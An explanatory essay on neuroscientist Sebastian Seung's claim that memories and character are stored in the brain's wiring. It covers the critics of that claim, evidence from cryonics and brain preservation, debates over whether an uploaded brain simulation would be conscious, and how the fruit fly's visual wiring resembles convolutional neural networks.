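# Sebastian Seung on brain wiring, artificial intelligence and machine minds

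## "I am my connectome": the claim of 2010 to 2012 and its first critics

Sebastian Seung is an American neuroscientist and computer scientist at Princeton University. He helped found connectomics, the field that maps how the neurons of a nervous system connect to one another. In a 2010 TED talk and a 2012 book, he popularized the idea that a person's memories and character lie mainly in that wiring. If this is true, people who hope to copy a mind into a computer would mainly have to copy its wiring, and neuroscientists should be able to learn something about a person's memories or character by examining their dead brain under a microscope.

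Seung began as a theoretical physicist, earning his doctorate from Harvard in 1990. During a summer internship at Bell Laboratories in 1989, he met Haim Sompolinsky, who introduced him to the theory of neural networks, mathematical models in which many simple connected units learn together. He built such models at Bell Labs and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he became a full professor. By 2005 he had lost heart. Cook (2015), in *Sebastian Seung’s Quest to Map the Human Brain*, a New York Times Magazine profile, explains that theorists argued over how the brain might work, but nobody could examine one closely enough to tell who was right. That November David Tank, a mentor from Bell Labs, told him about a machine in Heidelberg that imaged brain tissue finely enough to show single connections, and urged him to write software to trace neurons through the images.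 In January 2006 Seung went there with two graduate students to learn from the machine's inventor, Winfried Denk. Colleagues at MIT whispered that he had gone off the rails, and in 2010 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute stopped funding his lab. He moved to Princeton in 2014. In 2018 he joined the electronics company Samsung, where he became president of its research arm, Samsung Research.

A neuron is a nerve cell with long, thin branches. Where two neurons touch there may be a synapse, a junction at which one cell releases a chemical that makes the other more or less likely to fire. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or "spike", along its output branch. A connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Some researchers also use the word for coarser maps of the links between brain regions, but Seung means the neuron-level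 map. In his book *Connectome* (2012), he compares it to the route map at the back of an airline magazine, with neurons in place of cities. In his TED talk, *I am my connectome* (2010), he said the human brain has 100 billion neurons and 10,000 times as many connections, though he concedes in the book's notes that the second figure is probably too high. Only one connectome had been mapped at the time, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is one millimeter long and has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The biologist Sydney Brenner and his team took more than a dozen years to trace it and published it in 1986.

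### What the slogan claims

Seung had his TED audience chant "I am my connectome," then told them he had done so to help them remember the sentence, not because it was true, and that nobody had the technology to test it. In his book he put the claim more soberly, as "Minds differ because connectomes differ," and again admitted that neuroscientists do not know whether it is right. He told Time that the slogan was shorthand for the idea that patterns of connection somehow encode all of a person's characteristics.

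"I am my connectome" can be read as at least three claims, which are easily confused. The weakest is that wiring influences the mind. Seung states this without qualification, and his critics do not dispute it. The connectome hypothesis proper is much stronger. It holds that wiring stores what makes a person unique, above all memories, and perhaps personality and intellect. Seung thinks this hypothesis is plausible and important, but he includes a "maybe" or a "perhaps" in most of the sentences that state it.

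Seung does not make the strongest claim, that wiring alone would be enough to recreate the person. Late in the book he rewrites the slogan as "You are your connectome plus models of neuron types." He also warns that a perfectly preserved connectome might still lack some of the information in a person's memories. He does conjecture that destroying the connectome would destroy the memories. So on his view the wiring is necessary for a person's memories and may be close to sufficient. Journalists tend to drop his qualifiers. Cook, for example, omits Seung's "perhaps" when writing that a map of a human connectome would, as Seung has argued, capture "every memory, every skill, every passion."

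Seung's argument that the connectome stores memories starts from what genes cannot do. A genome is nearly fixed at conception, while the memory of a first kiss comes later, and identical twins share a genome without sharing memories. Something that changes during life must therefore hold the difference. Seung adds that the electrical and chemical signaling that encodes thoughts and perceptions can also alter the connections between neurons. It follows that experience changes the connectome. But experience changes many things in the body, and showing that the changes in wiring *are* the memory takes further evidence.

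Seung also had to answer a rival slogan, "you are the activity of your neurons," which he attributes to neuroscientists who see little use in dead brains. He argues that both slogans are right, but about different selves. One self is the shifting pattern of signals, which changes from moment to moment as a person gets angry and then cheers up. The other keeps its childhood memories for a lifetime and persists through dreamless sleep. Seung extends the psychologist William James's image of the stream of consciousness by comparing activity to the water and the connectome to the bed that guides it. Over long periods, the water also reshapes the bed. He gave Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome* the example of a smoker. Putting down a cigarette changes a pattern of activity, but giving up for life probably takes a change in the connectome.

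The best evidence that memories are stored in some stable structure comes from people whose neural activity nearly stopped. Cook describes Anna Bagenholm, a doctor who fell through the ice while skiing in Norway in 1999. She spent more than an hour in the freezing stream, her heart stopped, and her body temperature fell to 57°F (14°C). Months later she was back at work, and skiing. Her memories and skills survived without the usual neural signals, which strongly supports the idea of a stable store. Her case doesn't show that the store is the wiring, though, because cold also preserves the molecules inside neurons.

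Seung lists four ways in which a connectome changes, and calls them the four R's:

- reweighting, in which existing synapses grow stronger or weaker;
- reconnection, in which neurons create new synapses or eliminate old ones;
- rewiring, in which neurons grow or retract whole branches;
- regeneration, in which new neurons appear and existing ones die.

Genes guide all four kinds of change, and Seung sees good evidence that experience affects them all as well. It was an open question which of them stores memories. If learning is mostly reweighting, a map must record the strength of each synapse as well as which neurons connect in order to show what the animal has learned. Seung thinks electron microscope images can be used to estimate strength, since stronger synapses tend to be larger, but he leaves the accuracy of the estimate to future research. It was also unclear whether the connections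 behind an old memory last. When Time asked whether the wiring pattern is where memories are stored, he replied, "Surprisingly, nobody really knows." An overall pattern might persist while individual connections form and disappear.

### Reading a song from a bird's brain

Seung proposed to test the claim by reading a memory from a connectome. He had already raised this possibility with other scientists in *Reading the Book of Memory*, a 2009 paper in *Neuron*. In the talk, he used the example of a pianist playing a Beethoven sonata by heart. According to an old theory, the brain stores such a sequence as a chain of synapses, in which each group of neurons sets off the next when it fires. If the theory is right, the order of the performance is stored in the wiring even when the pianist isn't playing.

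Human brain regions that matter for memory are too big to map, so the book proposes a test in the zebra finch instead. A young male hears his father's song, babbles, and practices tens of thousands of times over a few months until he has learned a copy. He then sings it in essentially the same way for the rest of his life. The song begins in a brain region called HVC, which is a fraction of a cubic millimeter in volume. Signals pass from HVC through a second region, RA, and then a third to the muscles of the bird's vocal organ. Michale Fee and his collaborators had recorded HVC neurons in singing birds. The song repeats a motif lasting half a second to a second, and each HVC neuron that projects to RA spikes for a few milliseconds at a particular moment in the motif and is otherwise silent. A chain of synapses would produce this firing pattern, but the recordings alone do not prove that such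 a chain exists.

Seung sets up the test as a quiz with an examiner:

1. The examiner stains the HVC neurons of a live bird with a dye that lights up when a cell spikes, films them through a microscope while the bird sings, and keeps the spike times secret. The film also shows where each cell body sits.
2. After the bird's death, the researchers slice its HVC, image the slices in an electron microscope, trace every neuron, and record every synapse.
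3. A computer tries to unscramble the result. Picture a table with one row and one column per neuron, and a mark wherever the row's neuron connects to the column's neuron. In arbitrary order the marks look like noise. If there is a chain, some reordering of the neurons will line the marks up just beside the diagonal, because each neuron connects to those that come shortly after it.
4. The researchers submit this order as their guess at the sequence in which the neurons fired during the song.
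5. The examiner matches the cell bodies in the two sets of images and compares the guess with the recorded times.

If every possible ordering of the neurons leaves many connections that run backward or jump far ahead, HVC is not a chain, and Seung counts the rejection of a model as progress. The test can also provide evidence about the four R's. On one theory of song learning, the young bird's HVC neurons fire in random sequences, a few of which strengthen their own synapses, and one eventually dominates. If this involves reweighting alone, the chain will show up only among the strong synapses, and a map without strengths will be unreadable. If the bird also eliminates the synapses it does not need, a map without strengths might be enough.

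Seung says that a pass would yield an "ungrounded" memory, meaning that the researchers would know the order in which the neurons fired but not what the song sounded like. A pass would be the first good evidence of its kind for the storage claim, but it would cover only one motor skill in one species, which is far from a person's memory of childhood. A failure would be harder to interpret than Seung's account suggests. It would refute the chain model of HVC, but a defender of the connectome hypothesis could reply that the wiring stores the song in some other code.

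Seung did not run the test soon. Zimmer (2012) reported in *Discover* magazine that his lab had mapped too few neurons to take on the big questions. By January 2015 he was still planning the test, but in a mouse instead of a finch. Cook found him preparing experiments with Tank and the Nobel laureate Richard Axel, in which he hoped to locate a specific memory in the mouse's brain. It is unclear whether any laboratory has since read a song from a finch's wiring in the way the book describes.

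### What the wiring leaves out

The first critics mostly accepted that connectomes were worth having but asked what a map of connections omits. In a review also titled *Connectome*, the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte (2012) noted that many people already agree that they are their brains. Seung's claim is stronger, he argued, because it implies that minds don't depend on the dynamics inside each neuron or on the diffusion of neuromodulators, chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse and change how neurons respond. If minds depend on either, the connectome lacks essential information. Kriegeskorte also suspected that it contains unnecessary detail, since a theory of brain function may not need the exact shape of every branch. He still thought Seung had made a good scientific case for slicing and tracing as one route among several. Hand, in *Human Circuit Board*, reported similar complaints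 about the chemicals around neurons and the hundreds of types of neuron.

The book already addressed the neurons' inner workings. Seung grants that in principle every neuron is unique, because each has its own arrangement of ion channels, the molecules that produce its electrical signals. He proposes sorting neurons into types and assuming that all neurons of one type behave alike in all normal brains. Scientists could then build one model per type and use it for everybody. There are far fewer types than neurons, so nearly all the information, and everything unique to one person, would still be in the connectome. This is a respectable answer, but it rests on the assumption that Kriegeskorte was questioning. If learning makes two neurons of the same type differ, some of what makes a person unique is inside the cells.

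Seung faced the objections in public on April 2, 2012, when he debated Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, before a full hall at Columbia University. The science journalists Robert Krulwich and Carl Zimmer moderated. According to Hutton's recap, *Brain Brawl*, which appeared on the blog of Seung's own mapping project, Movshon had nothing against gathering information, but said, "I just don't think the connectome is the way to do it." He argued that a connectome describes the cells of one individual, whereas neuroscience needs the statistical regularities that different brains share. This is a fair objection to connectomics as a way to understand brains in general, but it does not apply to the storage claim, which is about individuals. Movshon also doubted that anyone could get from a list of connections to an account of how they produce a perception.

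Movshon's most pointed example was Todd Sacktor's work, which suggests that molecular switches inside neurons and at synapses help to maintain memories. A wiring map would not show these switches. How serious the omission is depends on what they do. If they keep a synapse strong, and strong synapses are visibly larger, the microscope will show their effect. But if they can change how a synapse behaves without changing how it looks, connectomics will miss part of the memory.

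Seung mostly declined to defend the larger claims that evening. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), written by a biologist who watched the livestream, reports that he left identity and immortality aside and talked about what a connectome could do for research. He joked that he only wanted to map some connections. Hutton adds that Seung hoped to map one cubic millimeter of mouse brain in his lifetime. That ambition was modest in hindsight, as his laboratory has since helped to map the brain of a fruit fly.

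The worm was an awkward case because scientists had had its connectome for a quarter of a century and still could not explain the animal. The map had helped, for instance, to identify the pathway by which a worm recoils from a touch on the head. But, as Cook wrote three years after the debate, nobody could say how the worm remembers or what makes one worm different from another. Seung replied at Columbia that worm neurons are hard to record from. According to NeuroDojo, Zimmer pointed out that this difficulty should not matter if the hypothesis is true.

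Zimmer's rejoinder is decisive against the claim that wiring alone suffices, but it is much weaker against "connectome plus models of neuron types," since nobody can build the models without recordings. Most worm neurons do not spike, so the standard simplified model of a neuron does not apply to them, and the 1986 map did not specify which synapses excite and which inhibit. Seung also argues in the book that the worm is a special case. Its 302 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron, together with its twin on the other side of the body, is its own type. The models might then contain more information than the map, and he calls the slogan "a terrible approximation for a worm," while it "might be almost perfect for us." His arithmetic is reasonable, and it means that the only connectome anybody had in 2012 could neither confirm the hypothesis nor count for much against it.

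No one had used the worm to test whether minds differ because connectomes differ. Brenner had wanted to compare normal worms with mutants that behaved oddly, but tracing the normal worm's wiring took all the effort. David Hall and Richard Russell later compared the tail ends of several worms. Pairs of neurons joined by many synapses in one worm were very likely joined in another, while connections made by a single synapse were often missing. Hall and Russell did not study whether the differences affected behavior.

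Seung concedes most to the objection that neurons also signal outside synapses. Neurotransmitter can leak from a synapse and reach a distant, unconnected neuron, an interaction that no wiring diagram will show. He writes that some of this might be simple to model, but if it turns out to be critical for brain function, "it might be necessary to reject the hypothesis." That would leave the claim "You are your brain," which is much safer but gives almost no guidance to anyone trying to copy one.

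Eve Marder of Brandeis University had evidence that such chemistry matters. She studies the neurons that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, in circuits of about 30 cells, and has shown that neuromodulators can fundamentally change what a circuit does. Cook quotes her as saying that the connectome is "absolutely necessary and completely insufficient" for understanding the brain. Seung agreed, and remarked that "necessary" was still a pretty strong word. Marder's result rules out predicting a circuit's behavior from its wiring alone. The storage claim could still be true if the chemical settings are temporary and the connections hold what lasts. It would be weaker if the settings themselves persisted for years and differed between people, which her experiments were not designed to test.

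## The 2012 case for uploading, and whether a simulated brain would be a mind

The last two chapters of *Connectome* take the connectome hypothesis to its most extreme application, the upload: a computer simulation of one particular person's brain, meant to continue that person's mind. Seung doesn't set the case out as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. A person's connectome stores their memories and character. The rest of what a simulation needs, such as how each type of neuron behaves, is the same in everybody.
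2. Somebody can preserve a connectome and later read it.
3. Scientists can model neurons, and the ways their connections change, well enough for a computer to reproduce the brain's activity.
4. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would be conscious.
5. So a simulation built from a dead person's connectome could be that person.

Seung commits himself to less of this than some readers assumed. He thinks an accurate enough simulation would be conscious, and he is "convinced" that finding human connectomes will become possible before 2100. He only explores the rest. He thinks that modeling every type of human neuron will take many years, and that a powerful enough computer could "conceivably" exist by the end of the century. His firmest claim about uploading is that if people want it, they must hope the connectome is enough, because simulating a brain atom by atom is out of the question.

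Readers disagreed about whether Seung's book supported uploading. A post on the forum LessWrong was titled *New book from leading neuroscientist in support of cryonics and mind uploading*, but commenters who had looked at the book objected that it compares both ideas to religion. In *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, Scientific American's reviewer wondered why Seung had not condemned a "seemingly absurd endeavor," and emailed him to ask whether uploading would ever happen. Seung declined to predict, saying his opinion about events so far off was no more likely to be correct than other people's. He added that transhumanists, who hope to transform the human species through technology, saw him as working for their cause "whether or not I believe in it." When Time asked whether an upload would be us or would only think it was, he talked instead about the difficulty of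 regenerating brain tissue.

### A test for cryonics

Cryonics organizations such as Alcor keep corpses, or just heads, in liquid nitrogen in the hope that a future civilization will revive them. Seung called this "closer to religion than to science" and proposed a way to get some evidence. The law defines death as an irreversible loss of function, but what counts as irreversible depends on the medicine of the day. If the connectome hypothesis is true, a more lasting definition of death is the destruction of the connectome. Doctors could not use this definition, since nobody can map the wiring of a living brain, but researchers could look for "connectome death" in a frozen one.

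Alcor vitrifies brains, cooling them with so much antifreeze that the water inside turns glassy instead of forming ice. Seung suggested slicing the brain of one of the dogs or cats that Alcor had preserved for its members and trying to trace its neurons with an electron microscope. Alcor usually receives a body hours after death, when the cells may all be dead, but only the wiring matters for this test. In published images, synapses seemed to survive the delay. Seung was less sure about the long branches that serve as wires. Someone tracing the wiring can match the two loose ends of a single snapped branch, but if many neighboring branches have snapped together, the information about which ends were connected may be permanently lost.

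In that case, Seung argued, resurrection would almost certainly be impossible, at least for the mind. Passing the test would leave resurrection possible but wouldn't make it likely. His conclusion about failure depends on the connectome hypothesis, though. If molecules inside the cells also hold memories, broken wiring might not erase every memory. A failure would also count against only the method tested, which Alcor could then try to improve.

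Seung allowed for two results, but researchers mostly couldn't tell whether the wires were intact. The antifreeze draws water out of the brain, which can lose half its weight or more. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a blog post by a proponent of brain preservation, earlier images of tissue shrunken in this way showed synapses, but the branches were too compressed to trace.

In 2026 Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine got further, in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. They vitrified rabbit brains without ice damage. When they washed out part of the antifreeze before examining a brain, the tissue expanded again and recognizable neurons reappeared, but washing out more damaged the cells. They also examined samples from a 73-year-old cancer patient whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before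 legal death and then went untreated for three hours, which is closer to what happens to cryonics patients. The cells looked mostly intact and regained their normal shapes when partly rehydrated. But the team viewed the rehydrated human tissue only through a light microscope, which can't show whether the wiring is traceable. Fahy has also called the frozen brain of a friend astonishingly well preserved, according to Futurism's *Wake Up Buddy*, but that doesn't show that its wiring can be traced. Seung's question is still open for the brains that cryonics organizations actually store.

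Chemical preservation has done much better. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who hopes to have his own brain preserved and uploaded, co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered prizes for preserving a whole brain with its connectome intact. Its *Judges* page lists two judges, Hayworth and Seung. *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won* (Prisco, 2016) reports that the two examined a rabbit brain preserved by Robert McIntyre's team at 21st Century Medicine and confirmed that the method worked. McIntyre pumps a fixative, glutaraldehyde, through the blood vessels to lock the brain's proteins in place, then adds antifreeze and cools the brain. The team later won the large-mammal prize with a pig brain.

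The fixative is toxic and its effect is permanent. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* says the procedure leaves "a very, very dead brain" that nobody could revive biologically. Hayworth calls it "cryonics for uploaders." The prizes are good evidence that a laboratory can preserve a large mammal's connectome when the fixative itself kills the animal. They are little evidence that the same could be done for a person who dies in the ordinary way, and the foundation did not support offering the procedure to patients.

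Brains from ordinary human donors look worse. *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (2025) found damage in all but three of its samples, one from a dog, preserved an hour and a half after death, and two from human donors. The researchers could follow some cell branches in the dog's sample and in one of the human ones. The delay before preservation seems to do more harm than the storage afterward. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026), gray matter from a fixed donor brain looked much the same whether or not the researchers had stored it at −20°C, and the damage was the kind they expected after death. This is one reason for interest in preserving brains after assisted dying, where a team can be ready in advance. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) discusses how this could be done.

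Cryonics might also work without uploading. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026) describes mouse brain tissue that worked again after vitrification and rewarming. Whole brains were harder. In the first attempts, they shrank to less than half their normal mass and their synapses stopped responding.

### From a preserved brain to a running one

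Researchers who can trace a brain's wiring are still a long way from reading memories from it. Hayworth's group Aspirational Neuroscience offers $100,000 to anyone who can decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static connectome, and the prize was still on offer at the end of 2025. On Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a recorded panel on the prize, one expert who has worked on the fruit fly guessed that researchers would struggle to read any memory even from a complete mouse connectome. The expert thought birdsong was among the easiest targets, but guessed that the finch's HVC does not contain a chain of synapses, which is the model Seung's own proposed test relies on.

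The simulation also needs good models of neurons. When Seung wrote, the most famous attempt was Blue Brain, led by Henry Markram in Switzerland, who had promised a simulated human brain within ten years. Blue Brain modeled each neuron as hundreds of electrical compartments. But nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so Markram chose at random which touching neurons formed a synapse. "Garbage in, garbage out," Seung commented. For the worm, researchers had a connectome but lacked good models of its neurons. A worm researcher later argued that a map of connections is not sufficient to simulate a nervous system. Hayworth replied in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that failing so far does not make something impossible. He is right, and that is a reason to keep trying, but it is not evidence that the map is enough.

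Seung adds that an upload must be able to change in order to learn. In simulations at the time, synapses could grow stronger or weaker, but neurons could not make new connections or grow new branches.

If signals outside synapses also matter, the model would have to represent where neurotransmitter escapes, how it spreads through the cramped spaces between cells, and which distant neurons detect it. If this proves too complex for a connectome-based model, Seung sees no fallback except simulating every atom, which might require measuring the position and velocity of each one. This leaves out many intermediate levels of detail. For example, a simulation could track the concentration of a neuromodulator in each small region of the brain, and how each type of neuron responds to it, without simulating atoms.

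Such a model would need molecular data as well as the wiring, and molecular data is becoming easier to get. On the 2025 panel, Andrew Payne of the research organization e11 Bio said his team could identify 24 proteins in the same sample where it traced the shapes of neurons. Nobody knows which molecules an upload would need. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Prize Overview* acknowledges that nobody knows which ones are needed for memory and identity.

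### How would anyone know it had worked?

For outsiders judging an upload, Seung adapts the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed for machine intelligence. Friends and family exchange typed messages with the person and with the simulation, and if they can't tell which is which, the upload is a success. Seung knows that friends and family can be fooled. In the sixteenth century an impostor moved in with the wife of a missing Frenchman, Martin Guerre, and had children with her. He was close to winning in court when the real Guerre came back.

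Only a side-by-side comparison exposed the impostor, and this is a bigger problem for uploading than Seung acknowledges. Any scanning method he can envision destroys the brain, so the original person would not be around to compare with the upload. Anything that talks like the person can also pass the test, so a language model trained on decades of someone's e-mail might pass without any brain scan. The test is useless until a simulation is nearly finished, so, as Seung points out, Markram could not have used it to judge whether Blue Brain was getting closer.

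Seung's other judge is the upload itself. Its word alone isn't enough, since people with brain damage sometimes deny that anything is wrong. But everyone has a model of themselves, built from a lifetime of introspection, and notices when they act out of character. An upload would inherit this self-model and could keep checking its own behavior for surprises. A more accurate simulation would produce fewer of them. This is a clever idea, and probably a good way to catch small faults. But the self-model comes from the same scan as everything else, so an error that made Ann's upload cruel might also make it remember Ann as cruel, and it would then notice nothing wrong.

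### One scan, two copies

Suppose that a laboratory scans Ann's preserved brain and runs the file on two computers, A and B.

Whether either behaves like Ann depends heavily on the connectome hypothesis. If it is true and the models of her neurons are good, A and B will both remember what she gave her brother for his tenth birthday. If it is false, they may remember nothing of her past.

The hypothesis doesn't address whether A and B are conscious. It concerns what makes Ann different from other people, and she shares consciousness with them. A and B run the same program on the same kind of machine, so presumably either both are conscious or neither is. Which is right depends on what consciousness requires in general.

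If copy A has a headache and copy B doesn't, they are clearly two individuals. Ann was one, so they can't both be her, and nothing in the scan favors one over the other. Seung compares uploading to moving the files from a smashed laptop to a new one, after which life goes on as if nothing had happened. An owner with two new laptops would be even better off, but two Anns would have to settle who owns her house. Seung jokes that destroying the original brain at least avoids the question of what to do with your old self, but making a second copy raises that question again.

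The slogan "You are your connectome" doesn't help, because it implies that A and B are the same person on the first day. A week later they have learned different things, their connectomes differ, and by a strict reading neither is the person who woke up. The slogan works better as a claim about where Ann's traits come from. Someone who cares mainly about those traits continuing can say that Ann has two successors and that this is as good as survival. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, called brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death," but accepting that requires a philosophical view of survival, which microscopy cannot provide.

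Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that programs can never have consciousness or moral status because anyone can copy, reset and repeat them, whereas a living thing is a unique individual that can't be restored from backup. This is a strong reason not to treat A as the one and only Ann, but a weak reason to deny that A has feelings, because if someone could duplicate a living human cell for cell, both people would still feel pain.

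### Could the simulation be conscious?

Seung's belief that an accurate simulation would be conscious fits functionalism. Cogburn, who rejects the theory, describes it in *The Simulation That Failed* as defining minds by what they do, whatever they are made of, so an upload needs only the right causal organization. Functionalists often argue for it by small steps. If one of Ann's neurons were replaced with a chip that responded to every signal exactly as the neuron did, her behavior would not change. The same would be true of each further replacement, until only chips were left. Ann would still say that she sees red and feels pain, and it is hard to name the chip at which her experience would have stopped. The argument assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does that matters, which opponents dispute. It is also about chips wired together like a brain, which are a different sort of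 object from an ordinary computer running a simulation.

A common objection to the idea that a simulated brain would be a mind is that simulated water isn't wet. Seung replies that no one can measure another creature's feelings, so you can't prove your dog isn't a "zombie" that acts hungry but feels nothing. He concludes that the dispute is "just your intuition against mine." But it's reasonable to doubt a program's feelings more than a dog's, because dogs share an evolutionary history with us and have brains made of the same materials as ours.

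The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block made a fuller case against machine consciousness in *Nature* in 2026. They argue that intelligence is not the same as consciousness, that running the right computation may not be enough for a mind, and that on some theories consciousness depends on the material of the brain. They conclude that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious," no matter how intelligent it is (quoted in Fleming, *Unconscious by default?*, 2026). The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that many leading experts give near-term AI consciousness a substantial probability, while Seth, Block and others think it is far off if it is possible at all.

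Intelligence and consciousness are different, which is a good reason not to infer feelings from a chatbot's fluency. The distinction has little bearing on uploads, because the case for a conscious upload rests on its sharing the organization of a conscious brain, however intelligent it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, accepts the distinction but notes that it is not an argument about future systems. Fleming objects that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as performing functions, that any ability a psychologist could measure in a machine counts as mere intelligence. That definition would rule out AI consciousness by argument instead of by experiment. It would also rule out consciousness in an upload, even one that reproduced every ability that researchers associate with consciousness in people.

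Their claim about material does apply to uploads, which are meant to separate what a brain does from what it is. They say the two can't be separated. If they are right, no scan will ever be good enough. But Mitchell complains that they offer hardly any evidence. They mention electromagnetic fields, metabolism and autopoiesis, the process by which living things keep producing themselves, without showing why any of these should matter for consciousness.

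Mitchell, a critic of both camps, also denies that the brain is a computer in the narrow sense, a device that strings together binary logical steps. Neuroscientists can describe an operation such as tracking an animal's heading in abstract terms, and work out how neurons carry it out, without assuming that neurons run a program. Mitchell calls this non-computational functionalism. It allows for conscious machines, but may help uploaders less than it seems to. If a mind consists of such operations, a machine that physically performs them might have a mind, but a digital computer that only calculates their results might not. Tononi's integrated information theory has a similar implication, because it ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of a device. Under this theory, a conventional computer would have next to no consciousness even while it ran a perfect simulation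 of Ann.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth judges real artificial consciousness unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. An upload would be about as brain-like as software can get, so it should be more likely than a chatbot to be conscious. But it would not be alive, and Seth (2026) holds in the Noema essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation.

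Fleming doubts that this would settle the question, because if scientists found the biological process that matters, somebody might one day reproduce it in a computer. An uploader would then treat it as one more thing to scan and simulate, like leaking neurotransmitter. Seth could answer that a simulated metabolism burns no fuel, which is the same objection as the one about water.

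## What the fly's wiring says about artificial neural networks, 2007 to 2026

Even if nobody ever uploads a mind, engineers might learn from connectomes how to build better artificial neural networks. According to a history by Seung and his co-authors, something like this has already happened.

### From cats to convolutional networks to flies

In 1962 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed a wiring diagram for the visual cortex of cats. They had found "simple" cells, which respond to a bar at one angle in one place, and "complex" cells, which respond to a bar at one angle over a wider area. They suggested that a simple cell adds up signals from a row of cells that each respond to a small round patch of the scene, and that a complex cell adds up signals from simple cells.

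Computer scientists turned this idea into the convolutional network, an artificial neural network that applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A filter for vertical edges, for example, produces a "feature map" showing where the vertical edges are. Later layers combine these maps to detect corners, and eventually faces or cars. These networks set off the deep learning boom around 2012.

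Seung's lab at MIT was already using convolutional networks in 2007 to trace neurons through electron microscope images. Much better versions later did most of the tracing for FlyWire, a consortium that Seung leads with the neuroscientist Mala Murthy. The networks also found the synapses, and people, including volunteers from the online game Eyewire, corrected the mistakes. In 2024 the consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain. It has 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm C. elegans, and about 54.5 million synapses.

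The software used to trace the fly's neurons turned out to resemble the wiring it traced. *Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint with Seung as senior author, sorted the roughly 38,500 neurons that lie wholly within the fly's right optic lobe into only 226 types. This lobe processes signals from one eye, which has about 800 facets, and many types have about one cell per facet. A single rule, such as "L1 cells connect to Mi1 cells," therefore describes about 800 sets of connections. A table with a row and a column for every neuron would have nearly 1.5 billion entries, but a table of types has about 51,000.

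Like a convolutional network, the fly's visual system repeats one small circuit at every position in the visual field, and the activity of all the cells of one type works like a feature map. The team calls the optic lobe "as literal an implementation of a convolutional net as one could ever expect" from biology. They also list differences. The fly's grid is hexagonal, and its circuits are full of feedback loops, which are unusual in the convolutional networks used for computer vision. Its connections also seem to depend little on what the fly has seen, whereas a convolutional network learns its filters from examples.

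The team's method may make the optic lobe look slightly more regular than it is. When they were unsure whether to split a group of cells into two types, they did so only if both new types covered the visual field well. But the main sorting used connections and ignored position, and biologists had known the most numerous types for decades. The resemblance to artificial networks is real, and probably reflects the problem both systems solve. An edge can appear anywhere in a scene, so it makes sense to have the same detector everywhere.

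The history supports connectomics less than it seems to, though. Hubel and Wiesel inferred their diagram from recordings, and as Matsliah and colleagues point out, nobody has mapped those connections directly. Convolutional networks therefore came from a good guess about wiring, and engineers had to supply the training methods, data and fast chips. In the preprint's passage on AI and in the *Nature* paper he published alone the same year, Seung describes a resemblance but doesn't conclude that engineers should now copy the fly. Since 2007, most of the practical help in his story has gone from AI to neuroscience.

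### Predicting what a neuron responds to

At the 2012 debate, Movshon doubted that anyone could explain perception from a list of connections. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried a smaller but still hard task, which was to predict what cells do before anyone had recorded them. Researchers had already used wiring to explain how flies detect motion, but only after others had discovered the motion-detecting cells by recording them.

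He chose Dm3, a group of three cell types whose branches run in three different directions. Biologists had known of such cells since 1970, but nobody had reported how they respond to light. Their strongest input comes from Tm1 cells, which respond when one small spot of the scene, about one facet wide, gets darker. Seung predicted the receptive field of each Dm3 cell, meaning the part of the scene that makes it respond, as follows:

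1. Place 745 Tm1 cells on a hexagonal grid, one for each point of the fly's image.
2. For each Dm3 cell, write at every grid point the number of synapses it receives from the Tm1 cell there.
3. Line up the maps of all cells of the same type and average them. Seung had 498 cells of type Dm3p, 454 of Dm3q and 321 of Dm3v.
4. Fit an ellipse to each cell's map and measure its angle and shape.

If $W(r)$ is the number of synapses from the Tm1 cell at grid point $r$, and $d(r)$ is how much the scene darkens there, the prediction amounts to

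$$\text{response} \approx \sum_r W(r)\, d(r).$$

Suppose a Dm3 cell receives nine synapses from each of three Tm1 cells in a row. A dark bar along the row activates all three Tm1 cells, for a total of 27 active synapses, while a bar across the row activates only one, for a total of 9. The Dm3 cell should therefore respond best to lines at one angle.

The real maps look much like this. The ellipses are typically about four times as long as they are wide, and the three types line up with the three axes of the hexagonal grid. One typical cell gets its strong input from three points in a row, although its branches stretch across many more. Judging by the cell's shape alone, one would have guessed a much longer receptive field, so mapping the synapses added information. Each averaged map is in effect the filter of a convolutional network, although the fly's copies vary from cell to cell, unlike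 a computer's.

The connections among the cells are consistent with this. Dm3 cells probably inhibit their targets, and each type connects mostly to the other two types rather than its own, so a cell that detects one angle would suppress cells that detect others. Neuroscientists had proposed this arrangement, called cross-orientation inhibition, for the visual cortex more than 50 years earlier. Each Dm3 type also connects to one of three TmY types, the one whose branches run roughly at right angles to its own. TmY cells excite others of the same type, which might help a fly see a broken line as continuous. Seung suggests that LC10e, a cell type further along the visual pathway, could detect corners, but calls this speculation.

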